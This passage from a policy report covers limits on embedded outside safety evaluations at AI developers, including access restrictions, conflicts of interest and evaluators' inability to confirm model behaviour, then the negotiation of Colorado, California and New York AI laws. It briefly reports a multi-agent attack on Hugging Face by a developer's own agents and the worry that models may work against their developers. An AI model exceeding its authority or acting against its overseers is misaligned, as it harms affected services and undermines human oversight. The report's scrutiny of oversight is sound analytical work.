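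Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If the logs Apollo can see don't cover that week and OpenAI declines to confirm the outage, Apollo can't report it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. It keeps readers from mistaking a gap in the evidence for a clean result, but they still won't learn that the monitoring system was off.

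OpenAI defends the arrangement by pointing out that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It says that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also describes the access as deep, since evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. These are real concessions that no law required. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's obligations under the White House accord, but not Altman's much stronger pledge. That seems right. An employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission, and Transluce has also said that its terms fall short of employee-like access.

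By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were disagreeing publicly about the terms they had signed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", while Apollo had planned to look also at testing and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called his statement a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the agreement and the requests that OpenAI refused. But if Meinke is right, Apollo could finish its four-month assessment unable to say whether OpenAI's models work against their developers.

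Employees may also have become more cautious about helping evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees can't be sure what they are allowed to share, and former colleagues told one of the three that they were afraid to speak.

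### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Evaluators need a developer's cooperation, but the developer can usually find another evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this as a lopsided relationship with potential conflicts of interest. An evaluator that insists on broad access may lose the assignment to one that asks for less.

Money can make the problem worse. METR receives free access to models but doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and Anthropic pays Accenture. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other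 significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Accenture might still do careful work, but it would have more to lose than METR by publishing a damaging report.

There is some evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems automating research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk. But Anthropic's new policy gives METR no power to stop anything, so the company can ignore such criticism or answer it with better arguments or evidence.

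Evaluators with better access would still face technical limits, and even one with every document at OpenAI might be unable to predict what the next model will do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations outside the test. It is harder still when many agents work together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

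Evaluators could more easily check whether a company does what it has promised, such as whether it ran the tests it described, acted on the results and reported incidents promptly. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI has this as its main purpose. The auditors whom the accord's signatories promised to hire by the end of 2026 could do these checks if the companies let them see incident logs and records of release decisions.

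## Have US state AI laws negotiated with industry and advocates stayed in place?

A company can't abandon a state law as it can its own pledge, but it can press legislators to rewrite the law before it applies. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before anyone had to comply with the original. New York's governor negotiated lighter duties for frontier developers before signing the state's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's 2025 law on frontier developers is in force, but by December 2026 it had applied for only eleven months.

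### Two failed rounds in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, rather than frontier models as such. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme, assess their systems' impact every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general within 90 days. Colorado has since dropped all four duties, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains.

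Governor Jared Polis signed the law reluctantly and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who had sponsored it, led a task force to do so, but in spring 2025 he dropped his bill to amend the law because few participants backed it. Legislators tried again that August with two competing bills. Both failed over who should pay when a system discriminates, the developer or the deployer (the organisation using the system, such as an employer screening applicants). One proposal would have made them jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full damages from either. In the end legislators only postponed the law to 30 June 2026.

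Governor Polis then chose his own working group, which met in private from October 2025. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes business and technology groups often taking one side and civil rights and labour groups the other. On 17 March 2026, Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously.

The vote was unanimous, but some members had reservations. Brianna Titone, another sponsor of the 2024 law, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that there were "many caveats to their 'yes' votes". The Colorado Technology Association said it had voted to move the framework forward on the basis of "targeted revisions".

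### What the group agreed and what Colorado enacted

The group's framework replaced most of the preventive duties with notices and rights for individuals. A deployer would have to tell people when software plays a part in an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer would have to explain the software's role within 30 days. The group settled the liability dispute by dividing responsibility between developer and deployer according to each one's share of the fault.

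Polis signed the new law, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May. State House Democrats said, accurately, that it contained "many of" the group's recommendations. The table compares the framework with the text of the law (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026).

| Subject | Working group, March 2026 | Law, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Within 30 days | Same |
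| Review by a human | Where "commercially reasonable" | Same |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; no new right for individuals to sue | Same |
| Liability for discrimination | Divided by fault | Same |
| Time to correct a violation before penalties | 90 days | 60 days; the attorney general can refuse it for knowing or repeated violations, and it expires in 2030 |
| Contracts between developers and deployers | Left alone | No clause may pass on liability for a company's own part in discrimination |

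Both changes made the law stricter. The change on contracts also protects the group's compromise on liability. Without it, a large software company could have required a small employer to pay any damages caused by the company's own mistakes, so dividing the fault would have made little practical difference.

The agreement held up fairly well in the legislature. At the Senate hearing on 5 May, 12 witnesses supported the bill, 10 asked for amendments, one was neutral and none opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and two labour organisations asked for amendments, although the Chamber's president had sat on the working group and praised the framework. The committee approved the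 bill 5–0.

Consumer advocates lost more in the rewrite than the friendly hearing suggests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Notices are a poor substitute for testing because discrimination is often visible only across many decisions. If software rejects 40 per cent of women and 20 per cent of equally qualified men, a rejected woman can learn that software was involved and ask a person to reconsider, but her notice won't show her the difference in rejection rates. The annual impact assessment required the company to look for such differences.

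Businesses made concessions too. The new law has no exemption for small businesses and no safe harbour for companies that follow a recognised risk management standard, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Fines can reach $20,000 per violation.

The state may struggle to collect many of those fines. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Since only the department can enforce the new duties, a company's chance of being caught will probably depend on whether someone complains.

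### The argument continues over the rules

The law applies only when software "materially influences" a decision, and it left the attorney general to clarify what that means. In August 2026 his office asked the public to choose between two standards. Under the lower one, described in National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), almost any nontrivial influence would count. The state would also presume material influence if the decision-maker saw the software's output and then made a decision consistent with it. An employer could rebut that presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a view before seeing the output.

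This leaves a large part of the bargain until later. If employers can easily say that their software didn't matter, they won't have to give the notices that consumer groups accepted in place of the old duties.

By October both sides were asking for changes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and when companies had to comply. Crenshaw also objected that the attorney general's statement that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" didn't bind future enforcement. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

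The state adopted final rules in late November. The companies' duties begin on 1 January 2027, but a court order may delay the attorney general's enforcement of the law past that date.

That order comes from a lawsuit xAI filed in April 2026 to block the 2024 law as unconstitutional. The US Justice Department asked to join the case, the first time it had intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Both sides then agreed to pause enforcement, and the court ordered the pause on 27 April. It also covers any replacement law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot begin enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request (Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026)).

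According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the order bars the attorney general from acting on any violation that occurs before those 14 days are over. If that is right, he might never be able to act against a company that violated the law in January, even if Colorado wins the case.

xAI may have a weaker case against the new law. The Justice Department mainly objected that the 2024 law made companies prevent unintended differences between races and sexes, and legislators have since removed that duty. xAI could still object to what the new law makes companies disclose.

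### California and New York turn to frontier developers

Colorado's new law does not regulate most frontier models. It exempts a general-purpose chatbot if the terms of use forbid using it for important decisions about people and nobody markets it or sets it up for that purpose. California and New York instead regulated the companies that train the largest models.

California's legislature passed its first such bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a way to shut them down and an outside audit every year, and the attorney general could have sued developers over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it applied only to the largest models,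 whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

Newsom then sought advice from a group of academic experts instead of starting a consensus process. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, follows that approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

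Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it because they wanted a single federal standard. The law passed anyway, but it leaves out much of what the industry had fought in 2024. Safety advocates lost the shutdown requirement and the state's power to sue over the harm itself. They also lost the mandatory audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030.

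Auditing returned in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on the subject with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports the enactment of one of them, SB 813. That bill began in 2025 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for certified developers. OpenAI had opposed the 2024 bill, which also included audits. The company may have changed its view after its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, or it may have found the new bills easier to accept.

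New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and aligned much of the text with California's law.

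The sponsors kept one important difference from California's law: developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They also gained a new state office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result, although both still wanted a federal law. AI Law Tracker gives the start date as 1 January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether companies will comply in New York, as is also the case in Colorado.

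### Does developers' support help a law to survive?

In these cases, laws that leading developers accepted have survived so far, and the strictest ones they opposed have not. But developers mostly gave their support after legislators had weakened the text, so these laws may have survived because they require less rather than because developers supported them. There are far too few equally strict bills with different levels of support to separate the two explanations.

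Industry opposition doesn't always stop a state AI law. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, arguing that it would add to the differences between state laws. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A company can also challenge a law that an industry association supports. The Colorado Technology Association backed the new law, but xAI can still challenge it, much as companies that didn't take part in negotiated rulemakings have sued over the resulting rules.

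### Deadlines and the threat of federal override

A deadline alone doesn't explain why Colorado's talks succeeded in 2026. The 2024 law's start date put pressure on businesses, which would have had to obey the law if nobody changed it, but legislators had faced a similar deadline in 2025 and moved it.

The federal government added a second kind of pressure in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Colorado group had already been meeting for about two months, so the order did not start the talks. The group announced its agreement three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuits did not produce it and at most sped the bill through the legislature.

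The order could still have made consumer groups more willing to compromise, because it made the 2024 law less likely to take effect. Suppose that law was worth 10 to a consumer group but had a 40 per cent chance of taking effect. Holding out would then be worth 4 on average. A weaker law worth 6, with an 80 per cent chance, would be worth 4.8, so the group should accept it. If the 2024 law had a 70 per cent chance, holding out would be worth 7 and the group should refuse the weaker law. The negotiators met in private, so outsiders can't tell how much they worried about federal action.

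The White House intervened more directly in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia said at a conference that he plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

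Hochul, by contrast, signed New York's law only about a week after Trump's order. Colorado still faced federal pressure after replacing its law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law could override some state AI rules, using Colorado's already repealed law as its example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

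None of these federal actions is a statute, and Congress has so far declined to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft of June 2026 proposed a three-year override instead. In a letter, 203 state legislators opposed the draft.

The FRONTIER Act, which two House members from opposite parties introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on frontier developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. The bill would leave states free to regulate the organisations that use AI, so Colorado's law, which the administration has attacked most, would probably be the least affected.

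Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one. That would help New York and California, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If Congress required incident reports within seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be stricter and California's 15-day deadline weaker. It would be harder to rank a state law with a faster deadline but smaller fines.

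Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes a sweeping congressional override of state AI laws less likely. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, states may now act faster than Congress because Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments. So even if the existing laws are safer from Congress, the election could encourage states to rewrite them.

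### When evidence could arrive

Of the three laws, only California's was binding on companies by December 2026, and eleven months is too short to show whether it will survive a new governor, an expensive penalty or a serious accident. Starting in January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time. Those figures will show whether the state is enforcing the law. Researchers will need data from the companies to find out whether software is treating applicants more fairly, but companies no longer have to produce the annual assessments.
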